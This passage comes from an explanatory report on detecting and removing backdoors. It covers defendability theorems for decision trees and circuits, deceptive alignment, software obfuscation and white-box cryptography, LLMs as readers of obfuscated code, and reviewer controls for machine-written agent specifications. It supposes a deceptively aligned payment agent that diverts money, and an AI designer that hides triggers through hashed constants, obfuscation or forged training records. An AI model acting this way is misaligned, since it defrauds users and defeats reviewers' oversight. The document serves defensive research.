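The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth algorithm takes exponential time, so the defense that uses it is mainly of theoretical interest. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a defender can reach any chosen confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p. The condition on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computation can fail when the disagreement rate is larger.

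Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same vote, but replaces the slow prediction algorithm with the efficient learner. For an overall failure rate below 1 percent, the proof uses 922 votes from a learner whose error rate and chance of failure are each at most 1 in 1,200. The 64-bit functions with secret sets are efficiently PAC learnable because each example is a linear equation, and the learner just finds a set that satisfies them all. By a standard bound, 62,000 examples per vote are enough for any D. The defender then needs about 57 million runs of the design and has to solve 922 systems of equations in 64 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can do. This works if ε is below about 1 in 310,000.

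A class can also be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of 2ⁿ functions that get their answers from a random oracle, the imaginary public source of random answers described earlier. No efficient learner can predict these functions. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random oracle, but the proof doesn't carry over directly because two keys might produce nearly the same function.

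This is hardly a defense, since there is no backdoor to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class to allow each function one exception, a special input and its output, which the function's description must state openly. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether x′ is the special input. They admit that the example is "somewhat contrived". The defender can detect the backdoor without learning only because the designer cannot hide the exception.

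### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class with a defense that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, going left for a 0 and right for a 1, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. A tree's size is its number of leaves. If all inputs are equally likely and the path to a leaf checks k different bits, one input in 2ᵏ reaches that leaf.

The defender runs the tree on x′, counts the bits it checks, and rejects x′ if the count is too high. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target failure rate of 1 percent, the method of Christiano and colleagues rejects any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits.

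A clean tree seldom sets off this alarm. A leaf at depth 17 or more receives at most one input in 131,072, so even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, they would together receive under 0.8 percent of random inputs. (They can't all be that deep, because every input has to reach some leaf.)

To see why the alarm catches triggers, suppose the original tree checks 16 bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks k. Any input that matches the trigger on all these bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, and the two leaves give different answers, so the trees differ on at least one input in 2^(16+k). If the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 10 billion, 16 + k must be at least 34, so k is at least 18 and the defender rejects the trigger. If the original tree checks fewer than 16 bits, the backdoored tree must check even more. The defense can miss a trigger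 only if its path in the original tree was already 17 bits or longer, which happens in less than 0.8 percent of random draws.

The attacker's backdoor must affect very few inputs to stay within the limit, but in a small tree, an answer that affects so few inputs has to be at the end of a long path.

This defense needs no random examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. A defender who has the tree can run it on any inputs they choose, so they could also relearn it using an efficient method that exists for that case. But such methods generally need at least as many examples as there are input bits. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method that learns these trees from uniformly random examples alone.

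The proof requires the input bits to be independent, as they are under a uniform distribution. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition, because its letters depend heavily on one another. Inputs might often follow a path that checks 40 bits if most of those bits spell out a common word, and the depth of a leaf would then be a poor measure of how rare its inputs are.

### Circuits in general

Defense fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if two assumptions hold. Theorem 5.5 of Christiano and colleagues, which ARC's shorter account cites as Theorem 5.2, can be stated as follows:

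If one-way functions exist and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable.

The proof combines iO with puncturable pseudorandom functions, the same tools that Sahai and Waters used for encryption. It also shows that even if all inputs are equally likely and the attacker changes the answer to only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, no polynomial-time defender can win with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) for any polynomial p. The defender therefore does only negligibly better than chance, even with the complete circuit and the trigger itself in view.

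When a design checks for its trigger with a simple hashed comparison, the trigger is hard to find, but a defender who runs the design on it can see the special branch execute. The theorem implies that, for at least some original functions, an attacker can avoid leaving even that sign.

A defender with unlimited computing power would easily defeat the same attack. Suppose the circuits have 128-bit inputs and descriptions of at most a million bits, so that the VC dimension is at most about a million. If the attacker changes the answer on one input, ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound 15dε on the failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻³². The circuit therefore contains the information that identifies the trigger, and the only obstacle is the time needed to extract it. Christiano and colleagues point out that earlier research found that defending against adversarial examples can also be possible in principle but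 computationally hard. These are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model err.

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the attacker chooses both the original function and the backdoored one, so it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in a particular useful program. Published forms of iO are also far too slow to use in practice, though ARC notes that the same proof might work with a different cryptographic tool.

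In the proof, the attacker uses a secret key. ARC observes that a defender who had this key could easily tell the original function from the backdoored one. The theorem therefore applies to defenders who receive only the finished circuit, and doesn't rule out an efficient defense for those who also know how the attacker made it.

### The open case of shallow circuits

Polynomial-size circuits whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with the input length are an important class between small decision trees and general circuits. They compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. Christiano and colleagues ask whether this class is efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions, and the answer is unknown.

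Kearns and Valiant showed that the class is not efficiently PAC learnable if computing cube roots modulo a large composite number is as hard as cryptographers think. Under that assumption, learning won't provide the defense. The proof of Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the question either. The rules require f\* to belong to the class, but the definition of iO doesn't limit the number of layers in an obfuscated circuit, so the circuit may have too many layers to belong.

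One hope is a defense that looks at how the circuit arrives at its answer, as the one for decision trees does. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses *mechanistic*. A natural attempt would be to run the formula on x′, record the inputs to every gate, and raise an alarm if some gate receives a combination that it would rarely receive on random inputs. An example by Thomas Read shows that this isn't enough. With four input bits, the original formula is

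f = x₄ AND x₃,

and the altered one is

f\* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

Multiplying out the second formula gives (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃). It differs from f only on the input 1110, for which f gives 0 and f\* gives 1. But on random inputs, every gate in f\* receives each of the four possible combinations of input values at least one time in eight, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger input.

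The same pattern works for formulas of any length. With 101 input bits, the two formulas still disagree on only one of the 2¹⁰¹ inputs, and the figure of one in eight still holds for every gate. But the multiplied-out version contains a part that equals 1 only if the first 100 bits are all 1s, which happens for one random input in 2¹⁰⁰. A defender who multiplied out the formula before watching the gates would notice the trigger at once.

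Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense for formulas might begin by rewriting them this way, but they don't have a general method. Multiplying out can make a formula exponentially longer, so the defender would need to know which parts to rewrite. Nobody appears to have published an answer to their question since.

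## How far the theorems apply to trained networks and ordinary software

The theorems are about designers who hide things on purpose, using the best methods the mathematics allows. Most real designs are made differently. Nobody writes the weights of a large neural network by hand, and the tools companies use to obfuscate software have no proof of security. The theorems might still be informative about these designs, but they don't apply automatically.

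### A trained network as a backdoored function

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly because of *deceptive alignment*, a problem that could arise without any attacker. Hubinger and four colleagues named it in 2019. A deceptively aligned system behaves well while its inputs suggest it is in training and behaves differently once they suggest that training is over.

For example, an agent that handles payments might process every invoice correctly in training, where the bank accounts are simulated, and divert money when it recognizes a real account. It would match an honest agent on nearly every training input, just as a backdoored function matches the original. ARC and Christiano and colleagues match up the two problems as follows:

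| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function f\* | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x\* | An input on which the model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The training process |

The defender is whoever monitors the model in use. Run-time detection suits this problem because the people running a model can examine each input as it arrives and can still change the model.

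The analogy also gives a reason to expect the disagreement rate, ε, to be small. Suppose developers train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7 billion examples. If the model misbehaved on one training input in a billion, it would do so about seven times, and training would tend to correct it, so only rarer misbehavior is likely to remain. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension, which for a network is similar to the number of parameters. Under that condition, a defender with unlimited time can win the backdoor game.

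### Where the analogy fails

ARC doubts that this success would carry over to deceptive alignment. An unrestricted attacker always wins, so the game has to restrict the attacker, and any restriction may be unrealistic for a training process. For example, the game requires the backdoor to work for a randomly drawn trigger, but training does not. In the payments example, the trigger is whatever convinces the agent that an account is real. That depends on the agent's reasoning, and training may never have included such an input.

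The relearning defense, in which newly trained models vote on each input, is guaranteed to work only against random triggers. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger such as an account unlike any in the training data. The new models might themselves be deceptive, since a similar learning process produced the suspect model. They would then all divert the money, and the defender would accept the input because the vote was unanimous.

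Other forms of regularization, which favor simple or typical functions, could have the same weakness. ARC notes a common worry that these methods would favor deception, because reasoning about how to reach a goal is a more general strategy than learning many separate habits. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in their method of picking a random function close to the given one. They hope this method could also detect strange behavior in a model that nobody has altered.

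Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about mechanistic defenses, which are based on how a design reaches its answer. If a deceptive model has to detect whether it is in training, some part of its computation does this. A defender who could identify that part could watch for inputs that make it respond unusually, without training anything new. But they acknowledge they have few examples of such defenses, and their main one is for decision trees.

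Developers can also keep the training data and record how the weights changed, which is information the defender in the game doesn't get. In the proof that general circuits cannot be defended, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could expose the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might help in the same way, and they propose studying games in which the defender learns how the attacker built the function. They don't prove that training records contain enough information to expose a backdoor.

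### Whether training obfuscates a network

In that proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, so even its normal answers look like random bits. To add the backdoor, the attacker punctures the key at the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer for that input, and obfuscates the result. ARC and Christiano et al. both think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this. One could conclude that the theorem is irrelevant to trained networks.

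ARC does not draw that conclusion. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, and observes that most trained networks remain largely unreadable to the researchers who study them. ARC's 2025 progress report, described earlier, is consistent with this view. These are researchers' judgments, not measurements of how much of a large model anyone can read.

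A network that is unreadable in this informal sense may become readable later. People have failed to read it with the tools they have tried so far, but a better tool could succeed without contradicting any cryptographic assumption. Indistinguishability obfuscation is meant to hold against every efficient inspector, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it would be a mistake to treat the theorem as a prediction about trained networks.

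If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient defense works for every circuit. Neural networks can compute essentially everything that circuits can, so no efficient defense works for every network. An interpretability method that succeeds on trained networks must therefore rely on something that training tends to leave behind and that a deliberately obfuscated network can lack.

A reviewer who receives only a network's weights may not know whether ordinary training produced all of them. An AI system asked for a design could train a network and then alter it, or write some of the weights directly. In the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, the attacker runs a modified version of a standard training algorithm and can then use a secret key to alter any input slightly and change the model's answer.

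Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a possible run-time remedy for this backdoor. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs the model on all of them, and averages the answers. Random alterations almost never reproduce the attacker's signal, so the average should be close to the answer the model would give without the backdoor, provided that small changes to an input normally cause only small changes in the output. That condition is plausible for recognizing objects in photographs, but much less so for an agent that runs computer commands, where one character can determine which files it deletes.

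### How programmers obfuscate software

Everyday obfuscation tools replace meaningful names, remove comments, and rewrite small pieces of a program without changing what it does. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests six common rewritings, of which three illustrate the general approach:

- *Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions* make simple calculations look complicated. The sum x + y equals (x ⊕ y) + 2(x AND y), where the two logical operations work on each pair of bits. For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 = 8.
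- *Opaque predicates* are conditions whose outcome never changes but isn't obvious. For every whole number x, x(x + 1) is even, so a branch that runs only when it is odd never runs. The designer can fill that branch with misleading code.
- *Control-flow flattening* cuts a program into blocks and puts them all inside one loop. A number determines which block runs next, so a reader sees the blocks but not their order.

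Programmers usually combine several obfuscation techniques. Finding out whether a condition always has the same outcome is in principle as hard as circuit satisfiability, but in practice obfuscation tools often reuse the same code. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) points out that if a tool inserts the same sequence of instructions every time, a pattern matcher will soon find every copy. Once an analyst knows that a condition is always true, one edit in Ghidra, a program for examining machine code, removes the false branch from view. Control-flow flattening is harder to undo because no single edit restores the original order.

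### Judging the strength of obfuscation

For decades, researchers have judged obfuscation methods by four criteria that Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed in 1997 and 1998. *Potency* is how much more complex the code becomes, by a measure such as its length. *Resilience* is how well the obfuscation withstands automatic tools, *stealth* is how well the new code blends in with the old, and *cost* is the extra time and memory the program needs.

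De Sutter finds these definitions unsatisfactory. A designer can double a program's length with code that any reader immediately recognizes as useless. In 2009, Nagra and Collberg redefined a potent rewriting as one that makes at least one analysis harder and none easier, but their definition can also give odd results. Suppose a rewriting cuts the time for one analysis from 10 seconds to 5 and raises the time for another from 2 seconds to 8. The fastest analysis now takes 5 seconds instead of 2, so the program is better protected, but the rewriting doesn't count as potent because it made the first analysis easier.

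De Sutter's replacement has eight criteria. *Relevance* is whether an evaluation uses realistic programs, protections and attacks. *Effectiveness* measures the effect on attacks an analyst would normally try, while *robustness* covers attacks designed for the specific obfuscation. *Concealment* replaces stealth, and *stubbornness* is how hard the obfuscation is to undo after the analyst has understood it. *Sensitivity* is how much the results vary with the program and the tools, and *predictability* is whether a user can foresee this variation. The eighth criterion is *cost*. The framework does not combine the criteria into one score, because the right measurements depend on what the attacker wants.

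The cryptographic standard, the virtual black box definition, requires protection against every efficient inspector. De Sutter instead assumes that somebody with the whole program and enough time will always succeed, so the aim is to delay attackers until the attack costs more than it earns. A company selling a video game may be satisfied with a few months. A designer who wants to get a backdoor past a reviewer needs the obfuscation to last only until the reviewer decides.

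De Sutter also stresses that attackers don't have to use reliable methods. In experiments with professional security testers, the most experienced ones ran the code without reading it first, because they expected the protections to make reading too difficult. An attacker can immediately test a guessed key, but a reviewer who guesses that a program contains no backdoor has no similar test.

### The record of white-box cryptography

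*White-box cryptography* is meant to hide a secret key inside an encryption program that an attacker can read and run. Companies use it to protect films and mobile payments. Chow and three colleagues published the first designs in 2003, including one for AES, a widely used encryption standard.

Their method writes the encryption as a network of lookup tables and scrambles each table with random encodings that other tables undo. For example, one table might replace each 8-bit number with another, using one byte of the key. If the designer shuffles the table's 256 possible outputs at random, the new table is equally likely to be any rearrangement of the 256 numbers, whatever the key byte was, so an attacker learns nothing about the key from that table alone. But the tables have to work together, so an attacker can learn more by studying several at once. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke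 the AES design in 2004.

In 2016, Bos and three colleagues showed that attackers can often recover the key automatically, with little understanding of the code. Their approach broke most existing designs. The attacker runs the program on many inputs and records the values it handles. For each of the 256 possible values of one key byte, the attacker predicts an intermediate result and checks whether the records match it unusually well. Guessing one byte at a time, the attacker needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for a 16-byte key instead of 2¹²⁸.

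The WhibOx contests invited designers to submit programs with hidden keys and let anyone attack them. Each contest lasted four to five months.

| Year | Task | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA digital signatures | 97 | At most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA digital signatures | 47 | Almost 5 days |

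Three programs from 2019 were still unbroken when the contest ended, but attackers broke them later. Designers submitted 265 programs in total, and none stayed secure.

This is strong evidence against the hiding methods that people have tried, but it doesn't prove that no program can hide an AES key. The attackers also had an easier task than a reviewer does. They knew that every program contained a key and which public algorithm used it, and they could test any key they found. A reviewer looking for harmful behavior may not know what it would look like, or whether there is any.

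### Language models as readers of code

Reviewers can now also ask language models to read code for them, and good models lose little accuracy on short, lightly obfuscated functions. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate solutions to 164 small programming problems from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python, then ran tests on the translations. Obfuscation reduced GPT-4.1's success rate from 92.9 to 90.0 percent, and that of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, from 71.8 to 59.6 percent.

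Asking the models to clean up the code first did not help six of the seven. GPT-4.1's success rate fell further, to 86.8 percent. With cleanup, it correctly translated about 70 percent of the programs that it had previously translated only before obfuscation, but it failed on about 8 percent of the much larger group that it had translated both before and after obfuscation. The problems come from a well-known public collection, so the models may have recognized some of them.

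Cleaned-up code can also mislead a human reader. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested nine models on pseudocode, a readable approximation of a program reconstructed from its machine code. The pseudocode couldn't be run, so the researchers scored each restoration by its similarity to the unobfuscated version. Code obfuscated with bogus branches scored 71.0 percent before any restoration. DeepSeek-R1's restorations reduced a standard estimate of reading effort by 63 percent but scored 69.4 percent, making them slightly less faithful by this imperfect measure. A reviewer who reads only the restoration may therefore approve a program that differs from the one submitted.

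Programs are harder to restore when they are longer or more heavily obfuscated. In *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a test on JavaScript, the share of restored programs that ran correctly fell by 34 percentage points for the model Mixtral as program length rose from 100–200 characters to 900–1,000, but by only 5 points for Codestral, a model specialized in code. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which flattening and bogus branches each reduced the success rate of decompilation by more than 70 percent.

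We can infer little from these results about the strongest current models. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) gave several of those models a much harder test. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They then produced 262 versions, many of which used protections drawn from a set of 44. The models received the machine code but not the source code, usually with some supporting material such as a player manual or recorded network traffic. Some tasks were to undo the effects of simulated malware. Others were to find game behaviors that a player would never reach through normal play, which is close to searching for a backdoor trigger.

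Under a standard budget, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5 percent of the versions it was graded on, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9 percent. Adding the protections to an otherwise unchanged program lowered Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and weaker models scored close to zero. GPT-6 Astra did far better in a separate test with no spending limit and its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. It reached 99.2 percent when only one of four attempts had to be correct. The protections barely affected its score but raised its cost per point by half.

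Astra's result suggests that even elaborate everyday obfuscation will not stop a reader with a strong enough model and a large budget. But the test had a grader that knew the correct answers. A reviewer would have to tell which of several attempts is right without one, which Spence and colleagues note is still difficult.

In *Reveree* (2026), Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from security contests, in which the solver must extract a secret string from a program. On hard puzzles, the models usually mapped out the program's structure but then failed to work out what it did or what input it required. More time, money or reasoning effort turned few of these failures into successes. For one of the two puzzle collections, models could sometimes give the secret string from the puzzle's description alone, so some successes may have come from memory.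 In *CREBench* (2026), a similar test on 432 cryptographic programs, the best of eight models recovered 59 percent of the secrets. That test left out professional obfuscators, whose output is often too long for a model to process at once.

Spence and colleagues found that removing names from a program considerably reduced the models' performance, while compiler optimization, a traditional obstacle for human analysts, had little effect. They take this as a sign that the models rely more on names than on instructions. A dishonest designer could exploit this by leaving reassuring names in the program.

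### When a failed search counts as evidence

Contests and benchmarks involve real secrets that someone has a realistic chance of finding. While developing their test, Spence and colleagues found that one agent had located a hidden behavior by searching for readable text, because the program still contained the behavior's internal name, so they removed it. A careful designer would do the same, and could also store a random 128-bit trigger only as a hash, which even a better code reader couldn't reverse unless the hash function was weak. De Sutter acknowledges that although obfuscation usually fails, obfuscation based on one-way functions may be an exception.

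Most software obfuscation and all ordinary training lack a proof that they hide anything. A reviewer may therefore be able to read the resulting program or network, but still needs a method that works. We can estimate how far to trust a clean report by testing how often the same method finds backdoors that other people have planted. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a design contains a backdoor, and the method never raises false alarms. If the method finds 90 percent of planted backdoors, a clean report lowers that chance to about 1.1 percent. If it finds only 30 percent, the chance is still about 7.2 percent.

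Both figures assume that the designer hides backdoors no better than the people who planted the test cases. If the designer is an AI system more skilled than those people, the method might find almost none of its backdoors, and the chance of a backdoor would stay close to 10 percent even after a clean report.

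## What a reviewer of machine-written agent specifications can demand

The theorems about hidden behavior concern an inspector who receives an arbitrary circuit and knows nothing about its history. A reviewer with the power to approve a design, however, can prescribe its form, ask how the designer made it, and alter it before use. The reviewer can also reject a design for being unreadable, without showing that it is harmful. Each of these demands helps the reviewer, but each has a drawback and leaves something unchecked.

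### How much there is to review

It is already impractical for a reviewer to read all the code a machine writes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from 535,496 lines of its original language into Rust in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that parallel copies of the model Claude produced the initial translation in about two days. Every change went through two adversarial reviews, which look for faults. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

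Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But people do use the new version. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its source files inside the Claude program on his computer, and concluded that it seems to be running on millions of devices.

A person who read 200 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 335 working days to read 535,496 lines once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's "2x" mandate, describes this problem in its title. A translation is an easy case because reviewers can compare the new program with the old one. A new agent specification has no original to compare it with, so the reviewer has to make demands that leave most of the work to the designer or a machine.

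### Restricting the form

The reviewer can publish a format and reject any specification that doesn't follow it. The choice of format can determine whether an efficient defense exists, since there is one for learnable classes and small decision trees but probably not for general circuits.

A reviewer can search a small decision tree for hidden triggers without waiting for a suspicious input. Suppose a tree with 1,000 leaves decides whether an agent may send a payment. The tree is equivalent to a list of 1,000 rules, each of which gives some input bits, their values and the answer. A program can print all the rules that end in "pay" in a fraction of a second. If the designer added a 128-bit trigger, it would appear as a rule that checks 128 bits. This works however the designer chose the trigger, whereas the run-time defenses assume it was chosen at random.

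A decision tree with 1,000 leaves can't read an email or plan a journey, so a reviewer who accepts only such trees gives up most of what makes an AI-designed agent useful.

A format can also be less restrictive than it looks. Suppose the designer may submit only a table of numbers, which a fixed public program interprets. If the numbers can make that program store intermediate results and combine them in any order, then the table is a program in a new language, and the designer can again write any circuit. The reviewer therefore has to restrict the interpreter as well as the table.

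### The record of how the designer made it

Obfuscation depends on secrets, such as keys and random numbers, that the designer uses and then leaves out of the finished design. The reviewer can require these secrets, along with the training data and every program that helped produce the design.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint, shows how useful a record could be for trained networks. It studies *poisoning*, in which a designer plants a backdoor through the labels of training examples. A hidden rule V, which may look for a single word or depend on a secret key, decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko asks whether a designer could use poisoning to install a rule that nobody else can work out, even with the network's weights and many correctly labelled examples of triggers and other inputs.

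If a designer can install a trigger rule V by efficiently training a model on labelled examples, a defender with enough examples from the same source can learn V the same way. Suppose 5,000 examples are enough to install V. A defender with 5,000 examples from that source can run the same training procedure and get a second model that responds to the same rule. If the designer's procedure typically misses 4 percent of triggers and responds wrongly to 1 percent of other inputs, so does the defender's. It follows that the designer can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

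A secret key doesn't help the designer. If it is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it isn't, it can reach the weights only through the labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the success rates of the attack and the reconstruction rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a problem related to learning with errors, both rates stayed at chance.

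This is of limited help to a reviewer who has never seen a backdoor in action, because they have no examples of triggers and the weights don't provide any. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting or removing a backdoor.

The paper is more useful as a guide to what the record must cover. Besides the labels, Kaneko lists five other ways for information about the rule to reach a model:

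- training inputs that the designer tuned to the rule
- the random numbers used in training
- direct changes to the weights
- a secret supplied when the model runs
- an outside service that the model consults

The undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues published in 2022 uses the random numbers drawn in training. A reviewer can choose those numbers, forbid changes after training, demand all the prompts, and refuse designs that consult outside services. A designer who supplies the training data can still tune it.

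A dishonest designer could also forge the record. Repeating the whole training run would expose this, but spot checks might not. If the record divides training into 10,000 stages and the designer tampered with one, a reviewer who repeats 100 randomly chosen stages has a 1 percent chance of catching it.

Vafa describes a cryptographic alternative in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the designer delivers the model with a short proof that it came from the agreed training procedure. If the honest party has private training data, the two sides can instead train the model together by *secure computation*, which lets them compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Vafa says there is "still a long way to go" before such methods are efficient enough for large models. These methods also can't stop a designer who chooses the training data from choosing it dishonestly.

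An AI designer could also choose a trigger within its own computation and never write it down. The reviewer should therefore ask for a procedure that builds the design from listed inputs, and treat any number the procedure doesn't produce as unexplained.

### Readable code and explained constants

Obfuscation hides what a program does but not the fact that it is unreadable, so a reviewer can refuse unreadable parts. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss an earlier method of planting backdoors in which even the clean models contain obfuscated circuits. A reviewer who refused all such circuits would never have to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones.

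"Readable" needs a definition that a program can check. One option is the *tabular expression*, which David Parnas introduced in the 1970s. Cai, Karakostas and Wassyng (2018), in *Secure and trusted white-box verification*, use a version that engineers have already applied to critical software. Each row has a condition and an action, and exactly one condition must hold for any input. A purchasing agent might have this table:

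| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Known supplier, at most $1,000 | Place the order |
| Known supplier, more than $1,000 | Ask a person |
| Unknown supplier | Refuse |

With conditions this simple, a program can quickly confirm that the rows cover every case and never overlap. To add a backdoor, the designer would have to add a row or complicate an existing one. If the new condition is a hashed comparison, a reader can at least see the long stored number and ask where it came from.

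Cryptographers answer such questions by deriving their constants from public sources. For example, the hash function SHA-256 takes 64 of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. A designer who must do the same can't pick a trigger α first and then store f(α). They would have to find an input that f maps to a number they didn't choose, which is infeasible if f is a one-way function.

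Some constants will have no such derivation, and the reviewer can limit their total length. If 40 bits are unexplained, a hashed comparison can use at most those bits, and about one random input in 2⁴⁰ will match. A reviewer who tries a billion inputs a second can expect to find a match in about 18 minutes. The designer could make matches rarer by searching for an input that also meets some constant-free condition, such as a second hash that begins with zeros, but each additional zero doubles the search time. Choosing among a million plausible derivations would also give the designer about 20 bits of hidden freedom.

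An AI system that can translate half a million lines of code in days should be able to rewrite its own code in the required format, so meeting the demand for ordinary code takes fairly little effort. The serious objection is that the demand would exclude every trained network. A billion 16-bit weights contain 16 billion unexplained bits, 125 million times as many as a 128-bit hash. The reviewer must either do without trained networks or accept the weights as the output of a recorded training run and require an explanation only of that run's ingredients.

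### A checkable explanation

The reviewer can also require the designer to prove that the design has certain properties. A designer who scrambled a circuit can still explain it, even if an inspector couldn't understand it alone.

For ordinary code, the explanation can be a formal proof. A *proof checker*, which can be a fairly short program, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. For the purchasing table, the designer might prove that the agent never places an order above $1,000 without asking a person. The proof is easy because only the top row places orders, and its condition includes the limit. In a longer program, the designer would state what must hold before and after each procedure and prove these statements one at a time.

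A proof covers only the property it states. The purchasing agent could satisfy this property and still place fifty orders of $1,000 in an hour. The reviewer has to think of the harmful outcomes and describe them precisely, and a designer who wants to cause harm will look for one that the reviewer missed.

Some harmless circuits probably have no short proof that they are harmless, so a reviewer who requires one would have to reject them. Accepting the weaker kind of explanation used in the no-coincidence conjecture could let through a design with a trigger. Interpretability research has not yet produced either kind of explanation for whole networks of useful size.

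### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A reviewer who can't tell whether a design has a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, and washing does no harm if there are none.

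In the main example, a tax office buys a model that identifies fraudulent returns. The model is right about 90 percent of returns, but its maker has built in a way to get any return approved and sells access to it to tax evaders. The proposed defense runs the model on random inputs, on which it is usually right, and calculates the result for the return in question from those outputs, without ever running the model on that return.

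This requires the correct answers to follow a pattern. Suppose the correct answer to a pair of numbers (x, y) is

f(x, y) = 3x + 5y + 2 modulo 97,

and the reviewer knows only that the rule is linear. The correct answer for (10, 20) is 35, but the designer has made the model answer 0. The reviewer picks a random step, say (4, 7), and queries the model one step and two steps away from (10, 20):

- At (14, 27), the model answers 82.
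- At (18, 34), the model answers 32.

The output of a linear rule changes by the same amount at every step. The answer fell by 50 between these two points, so one step earlier it must have been 82 + 50 = 132, which is 35 modulo 97.

Because the step is random, each of the two points is equally likely to be any of the 97² pairs, whichever input the attacker wanted to corrupt. If the model is wrong on at most one pair in six, both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. The reviewer repeats the calculation with 500 random steps and takes the most common result. The chance that half or more of the results are wrong is below one in a trillion. Vafa explains the same method for polynomials of degree d, which needs d + 1 points on each line and a model that is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

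Goldwasser and colleagues call a repair secure if the repaired answers are practically the same as those of an ideal clean model, or a random choice among such models, that the defender could have specified without seeing the suspect one. This must hold for every model the attacker could submit that is accurate enough on average, so the attacker's choice among them has practically no effect on the repaired answers. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on correctly labelled data, but usually has to assume that the correct answers follow the required pattern.

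*Local mitigation* corrects the answer to one input at a time, as in the example. *Global mitigation* produces a complete new model. Both have to be cheaper than training a model from scratch, because otherwise the defender could just do that. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for four cases:

| Correct answers are close to | Type | Queries and data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n real numbers | Local | Number of queries doesn't depend on n, no labelled data | Errors can grow by a factor of 20n |
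| A linear function plus harmless random noise | Local | Also needs labelled data | Errors grow by a factor of about n^(9/10) |
| A polynomial of degree d | Local | Queries proportional to d, no labelled data | Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |
| A Fourier-heavy function of n bits | Global | Polynomially many queries, labelled data | The model must be very accurate |

The errors grow because the defender has to extrapolate over a long distance. Each query has to look like a random input, and in a space with many dimensions nearly all random points are far from any given input. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of lying within half the radius of the center. To get a linear prediction right to within $1,000 with 100 variables, the defender needs a model that is right to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs. For a polynomial of degree 3, the model's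 error has to be around 700 million times smaller than the error allowed in the prediction, leaving out a constant factor.

In the basic linear method, the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the permitted margin. The version with harmless noise uses labelled data to estimate and subtract the resulting bias, so the attacker can't push the average answer up or down.

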